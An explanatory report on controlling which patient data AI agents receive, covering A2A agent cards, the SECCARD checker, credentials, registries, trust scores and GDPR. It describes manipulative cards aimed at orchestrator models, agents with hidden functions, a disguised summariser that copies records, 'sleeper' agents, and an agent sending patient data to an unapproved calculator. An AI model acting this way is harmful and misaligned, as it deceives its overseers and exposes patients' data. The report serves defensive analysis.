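The evidence favours giving different decisions to different people. For the clinic, the division could look like this:

| Decision | Example | Who decides | If there is no approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | The medication agent reads allergies | The clinic and its data steward, in advance | The field stays closed |
| Exceptional | The delivery agent needs the home address | Marsh, in reply to a full request | She collects the medicine |
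| Sensitive | The treatment agent requests the record of depression | A clinician confirms the need, then Marsh decides | A clinician takes over the case |
| Another person's data | The diagnosis agent requests the sister's illness | A clinician or the steward, since Marsh's agreement isn't enough | The agent gets a version without the name, or nothing |

Ordinary software would enforce the routine decisions. A model could withhold a field or trigger a question, but it could not grant access beyond the limits people had set. The requesting agent could report that something was missing but would have no further part in the decision. Marsh would see few requests, so she would be more likely to read them.

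None of the studies tested this combination, and it has several weaknesses. The first column assumes that someone can sort the requests correctly. PrivacyFlow's planning model makes a similar initial assessment of risk, and 27% of the failures its researchers analysed began there. Sharing an address is routine for most patients but dangerous for one who is hiding from a violent partner, and the clinic may not know that a patient is hiding.

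The division also gives most of the power to the clinic, which benefits from wider access and could label almost anything routine. A small clinic may have no data steward, or may give the title to the manager who wants the workflow to run faster. Patients could be allowed to inspect and tighten the routine list, but few probably would.

Asking Marsh less often doesn't guarantee a careful answer either. In Yan's study, people who had chosen to be asked approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests. Marsh may also refuse something the agent needs. If she doesn't disclose her allergies, the medication agent must stop and pass the case to a clinician, who may not be available overnight.

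## Whether an agent's own description can be believed

The clinic writes the role descriptions of the agents it builds. If it buys a medication agent from another company, that company writes the description, and the clinic may never see how the agent works. If a filter grants access by matching roles to data fields, the company can get more data by describing its agent more broadly.

Suppose the company is choosing between three descriptions of the same agent. The filter might respond like this to Joan Marsh's record:

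| Description | Fields released |
| --- | --- |
| "Checks antibiotic doses" | Date of birth, medical history |
| "Recommends antibiotics and doses" | The same, plus test results and allergies |
| "Coordinates everything to do with the patient's medicines" | All eight |

Even an honest developer has a reason to describe an agent's data needs broadly. The company loses nothing by using the broadest wording, but if the wording is narrow, the filter may withhold a field the agent turns out to need, and the agent will fail.

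### Four faults in a description

| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague wording | "Helps patients with their medicines" | Reading the description |
| Honest error | The developer wrongly believes the agent can dose children safely | Testing the agent |
| Outdated role | The agent used to check allergies, but another agent now does this | Comparing the description with the agent's current work |
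| Deliberate overstatement | The company adds "care coordination" to get whole records | Testing, unless the company has prepared for the test |

*Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes systems in which each agent publishes a summary of its capabilities and an orchestrator picks the agent whose summary best fits the task. Generic or overlapping summaries lead the orchestrator to pick the wrong agent. When the task concerns a person, this mistake also discloses that person's data. If the clinic's prescribing and delivery agents both "help patients with their medicines", the orchestrator may send Marsh's test results to the delivery agent before it finds the right one.

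An agent or its developer can unintentionally overstate what the agent does. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, study agents that divide up a company's work, including workflows that assign jobs based on the agents' claimed abilities. They list sending a job to the wrong agent and gaming capability claims as separate risks. A check designed only to catch lies would miss a developer who is sincerely wrong about what the agent can do.

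*Outdated role.* Developers change agents after deployment, and *FlyRoute* (2026) points out that the software assigning the work often still relies on the profile from when the agent was registered. FlyRoute updates each profile from jobs the agent has completed successfully. These successes help in choosing an agent, but they are weaker evidence of what data it needs. If the medication agent succeeded a hundred times with the whole record, it still may not have needed all of it.

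A provider may deliberately overstate what its agent can do. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares this problem to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. In current protocols, a provider either lists a skill or doesn't, and the caller can't see how likely the agent is to do the task correctly. A provider can therefore list the same skill for a poor agent as for a good one. Errors also build up along a pipeline. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time, even though every agent reports success.

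*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that when agents also report their own quality, exaggerating wins them work, and the system increasingly favours the most dishonest agents. The agent that gets the job usually gets the data too, so patient records tend to go to dishonest agents.

### The agent that poses as a summariser

Shi and colleagues warn about a malicious agent disguised as a summariser. The disguise looks like a case of deliberate overstatement, but it is harder to detect than most. A summariser has to read what the other agents produce, so nobody is surprised when it asks for all their results. Summarising is also easy for a language model, so if the clinic tests the agent on ten invented patients, it will probably get ten good summaries.

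An agent's description of itself can be true and still mislead. For example, an agent described as a summariser may do that job while its owner keeps a copy of everything it reads. No test of how well it summarises would reveal the copying, because the deception is about what happens to the data afterwards.

The clinic can limit the damage without finding out whether the agent is honest. A summary for Marsh might need the diagnosis, the drug, the dose and the date of her next appointment. If the clinic draws up that list itself and sends only those four items, an impostor gets no more than a genuine summariser would, though it would still learn that she has a urinary infection.

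### What an agent card contains

Agents from different companies need a common way to describe themselves. Google released an open standard for this, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Each provider publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file at a standard address on its website. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types, defines the card as a "self-describing manifest".

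Version 1.0 of the protocol has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, identify four that contain free text for a language model to read:

| Fields | Compulsory? | Free text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name; description | Yes | Yes |
| Skills, each with a name, description, tags and optional examples | Yes | Yes |
| Provider | No | Yes |
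| Addresses and connection types; version; technical capabilities; input formats; output formats | Yes | No |
| Login methods; login requirements; signatures; links to documentation and an icon | No | No |

None of the 14 fields is for listing the user data the agent needs. The input formats are file types such as plain text, and Google Cloud calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". A filter that relies on the card therefore has to infer from prose which parts of a patient's record to release. The protocol allows extensions, which could add a list of required data, but the provider would still write the list.

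An orchestrator uses a card in five steps:

1. The user gives the orchestrator a task and the addresses of one or more providers.
2. The orchestrator requests their cards.
3. It places the free text from the cards in its model's context.
4. The model decides which agent, if any, to use.
5. The orchestrator sends that agent the task, and the agent returns a result.

No person has to look at the card. The third step is risky because a language model can treat text in its context as instructions as well as information. The card's wording can therefore influence the model's decision in the fourth step, and the fifth step may then send out a patient's data.

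An orchestrator doesn't have to work this way. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) notes that skills have no formal meaning in the protocol, so matching a task to an agent takes either a model or the developer's own routing table. The clinic's three roles are fixed, so its staff could write such a table once and route records without relying on providers' descriptions. An assistant that looks for new agents on the open internet can't do this.

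A client's copy of a card can also go out of date without the client noticing. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that clients keep a copy of a card and periodically check with the server whether it has changed. The server may do this by comparing version numbers. If the provider edits the description but forgets to change the number, the clinic's orchestrator could keep using the old text.

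### What a signature proves

A provider may sign its card by converting it to a standard form, leaving out the signature field, and signing the rest with a private key. The client rebuilds the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the description since it was signed.

According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a signature on an agent's card lets a client verify that nobody has tampered with the card and that it comes from the claimed provider. Confirming the provider depends on where the client gets the public key. The signature can include a web address for the key, and a client that accepts whatever key it finds there learns only that the signer controls that address. Ghumare therefore treats identity as a separate decision, in which the client checks the signature and then considers whether it trusts the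 organisation behind the key.

| Question about the medication agent | Does a valid signature answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Has anyone changed the card since the company signed it? | Yes |
| Did this company sign it? | Yes, if the clinic already knows the company's key |
| Is the description accurate? | No |
| Does the agent still do the same work? | No |
| Should the agent receive Marsh's medical history? | No |

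None of the four faults would make a signature invalid. A company that overstates its agent's role can sign the overstatement, and the signature will still pass verification. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *ACAPTCHA* that the protocol can establish who published a card, but that the provider reports the agent's capabilities itself and doesn't have to prove them.

Signatures are still useful because they stop an outsider from replacing a genuine card with a false one and make it harder for a company to deny what it wrote. But signing is optional, and the specification recommends but does not require that clients verify signatures.

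### 310 public cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards at 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently read every card and labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 cards and discussed the other ten, which were all on the border between benign and suspicious, to settle on a label. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

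The malicious card mixed ordinary advertising with text meant to make other companies' models recommend the provider's agent first. The aim was to win work, but an agent that wins the work usually receives the data too. Some of the suspicious cards may be no worse than pushy advertisements, because the researchers count exaggerated or unsupported performance claims as manipulation.

These proportions describe public cards in 2026 and may not apply to the agents a clinic would use. Many businesses publish their agents' cards only inside a company network or to logged-in customers. The protocol also allows a second, extended card that only logged-in clients can see and that may list additional skills.

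A different search suggests ordinary mistakes are much more common than malice. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts connected with companies that offer programming interfaces and found 65 providers with a card. Fifteen had left it at an address dropped from the protocol in 2025, where a current client wouldn't find it. Twelve had listed their skills in the wrong format, and one card had no name.

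Lane concludes that 41 of the 65 cards fail a serious structural requirement. That number is probably too high, because the check appears to use field names from an older version of the protocol. For example, it counts the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error, although version 1.0 requires it.

Lane also describes a published card as a signal that can't be faked, since only the provider can put a file on its own site. This is true of the card's existence, but the provider could still write something false in it.

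### A check in layers

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, a checker that examines a card before the orchestrator's model reads it. They designed it to detect ten kinds of manipulation, in three groups. Some are meant to influence which agent the orchestrator selects, some misrepresent what the agent does, and some hide the manipulation from automatic checks.

The checker has these layers:

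- **Structure.** A program checks that the file has all eight compulsory fields.
- **Fixed rules.** Another program looks for warning signs, such as instructions addressed to a model, invisible characters, suspicious links, or skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. Each sign adds to a score. A total below 3 counts as benign, 3 to 7 as suspicious and 8 or more as malicious.
- **Judgement.** A language model reads the text and gives its own verdict. It has no tools or memory, so a card that manages to manipulate this model can't make it do anything else.

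The fixed rules always give the same answer for the same card, and persuasive wording can't change it. But they can't distinguish a boastful description from a misleading one. They rated the malicious card only as suspicious, while the model judges rated it as malicious.

The researchers let each operator decide how to combine the verdicts. A clinic might accept benign cards automatically and have a staff member read the rest.

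### How nine judges compared

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues ran the last layer with nine models on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 public cards, with the 28 suspicious or malicious ones grouped as untrustworthy. The second was 600 cards they made by adding one manipulation at a time to 60 benign public cards. The third was 260 manipulative cards they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write from scratch.

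| Judge | Untrustworthy public cards caught (of 28) | Benign public cards flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught | Invented cards caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% | 70.8% |
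| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 124 | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% | 25.8% |

All nine models read the same cards with the same prompt, but the share of invented cards they caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. Phi-4 caught every untrustworthy public card but also flagged almost half of the benign ones, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a model judges cards well.

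GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the untrustworthy public cards and raised false alarms on 5.0% of the benign ones. This sounds accurate, but benign cards are ten times as common:

- caught: 0.893 × 28 ≈ 25
- wrongly flagged: 0.050 × 282 ≈ 14
- share of flagged cards that are untrustworthy: 25 ÷ (25 + 14) ≈ 64%

So more than a third of the judge's warnings were false. If only one card in 100 were untrustworthy, the same judge would flag about nine bad cards and 50 good ones in every 1,000, so about 15% of its warnings would be right. A clinic that automatically rejected every flagged agent would turn away mostly agents with trustworthy cards. If staff reviewed the flagged cards instead, they might stop reading carefully because most of the cards would be harmless.

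With only 28 untrustworthy cards, the true catch rate for cards like these could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%.

The paper reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the public cards, 94.5%, which is true if a judge has to distinguish suspicious cards from malicious ones. On the simpler decision of whether to trust a card, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged 303 of the 310 cards correctly (97.7%) and GPT-5.5 judged 293 correctly. But the Gemini model missed around 30% of the deliberate manipulations in the other two sets, so it would be a poor choice if anyone were trying to deceive the clinic. A program that called every public card benign would have been right 91% of the time, more often than seven of the nine judges.

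The paper's headline result, a 97.0% catch rate with 1.7% false alarms, comes from the altered cards and the 60 originals. The false-alarm rate looks too low. The researchers drew those 60 at random from the 282 benign public cards, so each judge should have flagged a similar share of both sets, but all nine flagged a smaller share of the 60. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged three of them, but at its full-set rate it would have flagged about 16. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The full set's 5.0% false-alarm rate is safer to plan with.

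### The labels concern text, not conduct

A benign label means two people read an agent's card and saw nothing wrong with it. Nobody ran the 282 agents to check whether they did what their cards described. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it matters more for user data than for most other purposes.

The medication agent's card contains the phrase "recommends antibiotics and doses". If the agent only collects records, the phrase is false, but no judge could tell that by reading the card. The manipulative cards in the experiments, however, were each written to contain a problem that a careful reader could find. GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the invented cards with deceptive skills, but this is weak evidence that it would catch a modest, plausible lie.

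Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing conduct in *A2ASecBench*. They adapted demonstration systems from the A2A project to travel, healthcare and finance, then ran them with agents that misrepresented themselves in two ways.

The first was a false identity, where a model had to pick out the genuine card from a set of 11 that included ten altered copies. Averaged over several models, the failure rate was about 82% in each field. Random guessing would fail 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance. Signatures would help here, since the provider's key could identify the genuine card when its wording can't.

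The other was a false account of what the agent does, which the paper calls capability cloaking. Let *D* be the functions an agent declares and *A* the functions it actually has. Li and colleagues studied agents with hidden functions, which are in *A* but not in *D* (*A* \ *D*). A company that pads its description to unlock more fields adds functions to *D* that the agent doesn't have (*D* \ *A*). The summariser whose owner keeps a copy has every function it declares, but its description leaves out the copying, which is in *A* \ *D*.

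Each demonstration system contained one agent with hidden functions, and that agent went undetected in every trial. However, the systems don't appear to include anything that compares an agent's behaviour with its card, so the result doesn't show that hidden functions are undetectable.

The agents did worse at ordinary tasks, with the average score falling from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. A clinic that measured its results would notice a drop of that size. But an agent that only copies what it reads need not do its job any worse. The study also didn't measure how much user data the hidden functions exposed.

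Li and colleagues recommend checks that flag when a running agent's behaviour doesn't match its card. The clinic can do this for an agent on its own computers, where it can record every tool call and message. But an outside company's agent runs on that company's machines, and A2A is designed for agents that reveal nothing about their internal workings. The clinic can see what it sends the agent and what the agent sends back, but not whether the company has kept a copy of Marsh's medical history.

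## Evidence that can stand behind a declared role

A clinic that can't inspect an outside company's agent can still ask for evidence beyond the company's own description of it. Six kinds of evidence could help, each supporting a different part of that description.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A role that the clinic assigns | What the clinic wants the agent to do | Whether the agent does only that |
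| A credential from a third party | That the issuer checked a fact, such as a licence | Whether this job needs this field |
| A registry entry | Who registered the agent, and whether the entry is still valid | How the agent behaves |
| Authority delegated by a user | That a particular person gave permission | Whether she understood the request, and whether the job needs the data |
| Attestation | Which software was running | What happens to data outside that software |
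| A record of past behaviour | How the agent did on jobs that someone checked | Anything the checks couldn't detect |

### A role that the clinic writes

Grogan (2025), in *AgentFacts*, separates what outsiders can verify about an agent from the role that an organisation gives it. The provider supplies a file of facts, such as the underlying model and the results of security audits, and several outside bodies each sign the part they are competent to check. The organisation that uses the agent then adds its own layer, which sets the agent's role, permissions and time limits, so the same agent can have different roles in two hospitals.

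This removes the company's incentive to describe its agent broadly, because the company no longer writes the text that determines access. The clinic can still write a poor role, though. In Grogan's example, an agent that prepares a bank's regulatory reports sensibly gets write access to the reporting system as the deadline approaches and loses it after the report is submitted. But the agent also starts with broad access to historical financial data to "establish baseline analytical capabilities", and the example includes no test of whether the reports depend on all that history.

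### How a credential works

Suppose the medication agent asks the clinic for Joan Marsh's current prescriptions, so that it can check whether any of them interact with an antibiotic. The company that runs the agent has a licence to support prescribing and wants to prove it. With a digital credential, this could take six steps:

1. **Application.** The company sends its evidence and the agent's public key to an issuer, such as a pharmacy regulator. The regulator checks the company's registration and perhaps tests the agent.
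2. **Issue.** The regulator writes a short file that names the agent, the fact it has checked and an expiry date. It adds the address of a list of withdrawn credentials and signs the file.
3. **Presentation.** The agent sends the file with its request for the prescriptions. It also signs a random number from the clinic with its private key, which shows that it hasn't just copied another agent's credential.
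4. **Check.** The clinic's software verifies both signatures, confirms that it accepts this issuer, and looks at the expiry date and the list of withdrawals.
5. **Decision.** The clinic's own rules determine which fields to release, if any.
6. **Revocation.** If the company loses its licence, the regulator adds the credential to the list. The next check fails, but the company still has whatever it received earlier.

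The first four steps would be the same if the agent asked for Marsh's home address, or for the prescriptions of a patient it isn't treating. The credential describes the agent but doesn't show what data the job requires. Similarly, a pharmacist's licence doesn't entitle the pharmacist to read every record in the hospital.

An issuer could certify something more specific, for example that the agent checks drug interactions and needs current prescriptions, allergies and age to do it. If the regulator had run removal tests, the certificate would be good evidence, and the clinic could use the list as an upper limit on the data the agent receives. Someone would still have to decide whether the work for a given patient includes an interaction check.

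### Who signs the facts

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system built on such credentials. Grogan is a co-author, and the system also uses the name AgentFacts. An index record of at most 120 bytes points to a longer signed file, which lists the agent's skills, addresses, audit results and certification. A client can accept only credentials from issuers it has approved, or require at least two independent audits. The paper also proposes credentials that expire in under five minutes, so that a withdrawn one soon stops working even if a client fails to check the revocation list.

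A certification's value as evidence depends on who issued it, and the format allows an agent to certify itself. In the paper's sample record, Salesforce both provides a translation agent and issues its one-year certification, at the level "verified". A client that checked only the signature would get the provider's own claim about its agent, which it could have read on an agent card. The sample record also has no entry for the user data that the agent needs.

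So the clinic should keep a list of accepted issuers for each kind of claim and exclude the agent's own provider from it.

### What a registry checks

A registry gives agents names that others can look up, and it can mark an entry as expired or withdrawn. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a registry system modelled on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. Its three layers are a root that keeps the list of trusted registries, the registries that enrol agents, and resolvers that copy the registries' data and answer searches.

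To register, a company proves that it controls its web domain. The registry adds its own suffix to the domain, so abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn, and ties this name to the agent's public key and version. It then issues certificates, records the event in a log that exposes later tampering, and publishes the agent's description. When a clinic searches for a medication agent, the resolver returns only entries that have not expired or been revoked. The clinic can check only the certificates, check the log as well, or also compare the certificate with the domain's own records.

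The prototype registered an agent in 58 milliseconds on average. That is impressively fast for infrastructure, but registration that quick cannot include testing a language-model agent on even one invented patient. The measured review step took 4 milliseconds and covered only the name. The registry publishes a description that the company originally supplied. Zhang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe output, and they recommend combining the system with behaviour monitoring and audits.

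Timing matters as well. Resolvers update their copies periodically, so one could go on listing a withdrawn agent until its next update.

*AgentHub* (2025) describes a registry that deals with outdated descriptions. The registry stores every version permanently under a hash, a short code computed from the content, and keeps the agent's status and supporting evidence separately. A client that recomputes the hash will detect an edited description even if the provider forgot to change the version number, but it won't detect a change to the agent if the description stayed the same.

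### Permission that leads back to a patient

Marsh's own permission is a different kind of evidence. The OAuth 2.0 standard lets people give an app limited access, such as reading their calendar, through a token instead of their password. A token for the medication agent could record that Marsh allowed it to read her prescriptions for one interaction check. If that agent passed part of the work to another, the second agent's token would have to record that its permission came from Marsh through the medication agent.

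This becomes difficult when agents work for hours without the user or pass tasks on several times. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, has sections on both problems, as well as on consent fatigue and agents that act for several users at once. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts a July 2026 draft, *AI Agent Authorization*, that includes records of what the user confirmed.

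Such a record can prove that Marsh agreed, but not that she read the request. Yan found that people often approve requests that ask for too much. Marsh's agreement also doesn't make the data necessary.

### Proof of what is running

With attestation, secure hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a built-in key. The clinic compares this hash with the hash of a reviewed version. The IETF's list of *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* includes a draft on using attestation to authenticate client software.

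Of the six kinds of evidence, attestation comes closest to catching the summariser whose owner keeps a copy of everything. If the reviewed program can't store data or send it elsewhere, and the hash matches, the owner can't take a copy through that program. But the attested software has to include everything that handles the data. Many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, and a hash of the agent's own program doesn't show what happens there. Reviewing the code also won't reveal how a language model will respond to a given patient's record.

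### A score for past behaviour

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, turn an agent's history into a score that controls its access. Each check of the agent's work updates two running totals, *a* for passes and *b* for failures:

*a* ← γ*a* + 1 after a pass, or γ*a* after a failure

*b* ← γ*b* after a pass, or γ*b* + ω after a failure

score = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

γ gives older results less weight, and ω makes a failure count for more than a pass. Suppose γ is 0.9, ω is 3 and the medication agent has a long perfect record, so that *a* is 10 and *b* is 0. One failure lowers its score from 1 to 0.75, a second to 0.59 and a third to 0.47. If the clinic requires 0.7 for access to prescriptions, the agent loses access after the second failure in a row. An agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at about 0.75, so the score is deliberately lower than the pass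 rate.

The full system keeps five scores for factual reliability, behaviour, adherence to the role, social accountability and institutional governance. It combines them so that a low score in one layer lowers the scores of the layers that depend on it. This is meant to stop a "sleeper", an agent that cooperates until it gains access and then turns malicious while still seeming agreeable.

Nipu and colleagues prove that if factual reliability falls to δ, the combined score can't exceed κδ, where κ depends on how the layers are weighted and averaged. The bound can be loose. With five equal weights and the mildest whole-number setting of their average (*p* = −1), κ is 5, so a reliability of 0.2 caps the score at 1, which rules out nothing. A stricter average tightens the bound. The system also allows a separate minimum for each essential layer, which is simpler and works for any κ.

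The test was a numerical simulation without language models. The formulas held across 20,000 random draws, and the system revoked a compromised agent's access within a few interactions. But that agent was detectable because the facts it gave became less accurate. An agent that gives correct advice while its owner copies the data would keep a perfect score.

### The state of the standards

Official work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on it in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked organisations how they use agents and how to identify, authorise and audit them. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, from the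 conference Identiverse.

By November, the NIST centre in charge had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. It was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had yet to publish a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) In a post based on the responses, NIST observes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

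The OpenID Foundation considers existing frameworks adequate for agents that work inside one organisation or help users reach their own data (*OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*). Those frameworks would cover the agents the clinic builds itself, but the agent it buys from another company crosses an organisational boundary, which the foundation's white paper treats as a separate problem.

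*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, applies OAuth 2.0 and existing standards for identifying software instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors include staff of OpenAI and Okta. According to the IETF's record, a working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor. A draft can still change a good deal before it becomes a standard, if it ever does.

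All this work concerns agents' identities and permissions. A finished standard would help the clinic express and enforce its decision about Marsh's prescriptions more reliably, but the clinic would still have to make that decision.

### Agents that trust each other more

Better evidence about an agent could even increase disclosure, if other agents treat it as a reason to share. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how trust affects what an agent holding sensitive information reveals to another that asks for help. In the paper's example, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team's salaries, and the other agent also reveals each person's name and pay.

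The researchers wrote 19 scenarios about companies, deep-sea archaeology and a colony on Mars. They varied trust by adding sentences to the prompt such as "You trust Jay very much" or "You don't trust Jay at all". The table shows how often the first agent disclosed more than the scenario allowed when the agents ran in AgentScope, the main framework.

| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
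| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The direction was the same for all four models. The framework mattered too, since DeepSeek's agents disclosed too much in 38% of conversations in AutoGen even at low trust.

It is less clear how much of this is a fault. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire and the manager needs an employee's help to move the gold. GPT and DeepSeek never gave the door code to an employee the prompt described as untrustworthy, and always gave it to employees at the two higher levels of trust. The paper counts giving the code as over-exposure, although many managers would do the same. It also describes a strict count that treats any sensitive disclosure as a violation, and calls the result an upper bound.

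The software may also have caused part of the increase. The paper describes controls on disclosure that loosen as trust rises, and if the software applied them, disclosure would increase regardless of how the model assessed its partner. The 1,488 conversations average only about four for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework.

The "paradox" also requires trust to help agents do their jobs, but evidence for this is missing. Xu, Qi and colleagues write that Llama's task success rose from 0.05 at low trust to 0.71 at high trust, but those figures are its exposure rates, which are also what the chart they cite plots. The experiment supports only the conclusion that agents disclose more to a partner their prompt tells them to trust. Nipu and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim about task success as an established result.

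Two defences helped when trust was high. Splitting a secret between several agents cut Llama's exposure rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent that checked messages cut it to 36%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 50% to 39% with splitting and to 40% with the guardian. When trust was low, splitting raised exposure, from 5% to 15% for Llama. The researchers attribute this to extra messages that their strict measure counts as slight exposure.

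Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to over-exposure in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts. A clinic might therefore worry less about an obvious impostor than about a genuine medication agent that calls every request urgent. It would also do well to keep phrases such as "verified partner" out of its agents' prompts and leave credentials to the access-control software.

### Making trust matter less

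The clinic can use an agent's identity, licence and track record only to decide whether the agent may work for it at all, and use the task to decide which fields the agent gets. A better reputation would then never give an agent access to more of Marsh's record.

For an interaction check, the medication agent would start with no access and receive only the fields on the clinic's list for that task. Its access would end when the job finished or after a few minutes. Short-lived access limits what a thief can do with a stolen key and stops old permissions from piling up, but it doesn't recover data that has already left the system. The agent would also depend on the service that renews its permission, so the clinic needs a plan for when that service is down.

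The list itself can be wrong or go out of date. One way to find out is to compare the data an agent requests with the data it uses. Requests are easy to count. Use is harder to observe, and what an agent mentions is a poor guide to it, as Chittepu and colleagues found. But the clinic can test use from outside by sending the agent pairs of invented patients who differ in one field. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

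| Field | Requests per 1,000 jobs | Pairs in which the correct drug or dose changed | What the clinic might do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allergies | 1,000 | 61 of 200 | Keep it on the list |
| Current prescriptions | 1,000 | 18 of 200 | Keep it on the list |
| History of depression | 310 | 0 of 200 | Refuse, since current prescriptions cover any interaction |
| Home address | 640 | 0 of 200 | Refuse, and ask the company why the agent requests it |

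Even if none of the 200 pairs shows a change, the field could still matter in up to about 1.5% of cases, at 95% confidence. The agent therefore needs a way to report a missing field.

None of the registries or credential systems described above makes this comparison. It works even on an agent that the clinic can't inspect, because it requires only inputs and outputs. A company could try to cheat by making its agent's answers vary with the address, so the table counts only changes that a pharmacist would accept as correct. A company might also recognise the invented patients and have its agent request less during the test, so the clinic should count requests on real jobs.

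## Who is responsible under data protection law

A credential can prove who made the medication agent, but not who is responsible if the agent receives too much of Joan Marsh's record. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that responsibility mainly to the controller. Article 4 defines the controller as the person, company, public authority or other body that decides why and how to process personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor is a person or body that handles the data on the controller's behalf.

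An agent is neither a person nor an organisation, so it can't be a controller or a processor. The AEPD treats agents as a means that the controller chooses, like any other computer system. The ICO takes the same view under the UK GDPR. It expects some organisations may blame an agent for errors, but says they will still be responsible.

The AEPD suggests working out who has which duties by imagining that people do the agent's work. If an agent books an employee's business trip, the legal analysis starts as it would if an office assistant or a travel agency under contract had booked it. The controller then considers what the agent adds, such as logs, memory and a rented language model.

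In *Guidelines 07/2020*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says the controller must decide the purpose of the processing and its "essential means": which data to process, whose data, for how long and who may have access. A processor may decide lesser matters, such as security details. The essential means are close to the terms of a disclosure contract, so the law fairly directly assigns the decision about what an agent may see to the controller, which in the clinic example is the clinic. A filtering agent can carry out the decision, but the clinic is responsible for the filter's mistakes.

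### The clinic and its supplier

Suppose the clinic runs the diagnosis and treatment agents itself and buys the medication agent as a service. The clinic is the controller for the whole pipeline, because it decided to treat Marsh and to use agents to do so. The supplier is normally a processor. Applying the AEPD's categories to the clinic gives these results:

| What happens | Role of the other company |
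| --- | --- |
| An agent downloads a public guideline on antibiotics without revealing whom it is for | None |
| A rented language model reads Marsh's test results for the diagnosis agent | Processor |
| The supplier's medication agent reads her allergies to choose a drug | Processor |
| The clinic's billing agent sends the cost of her treatment to her insurer | Separate controller |
| The supplier keeps her record to train its own model | Controller for that use |

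Article 28 requires a contract between the clinic and the supplier. The supplier may process the data only on the clinic's documented instructions, must delete or return it when the service ends, and must allow audits. If the supplier uses the data for its own purposes, it counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

The contract therefore prohibits the dishonest summariser's owner from keeping a copy of everything. It doesn't help the clinic notice the copying, although an audit might. The AEPD also warns that online suppliers often change their terms or their product without notice, so it wants controllers to review both throughout the system's life.

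### When an agent calls a new service

Suppose the medication agent can't determine a dose. It finds an online calculator run by a third company and sends it Marsh's name, age and kidney function, though nobody at the clinic or the supplier told the agent to do so.

The clinic is still the controller. Article 28 allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it chose one whose agent could contact unapproved services. The supplier is probably in breach too, because a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor.

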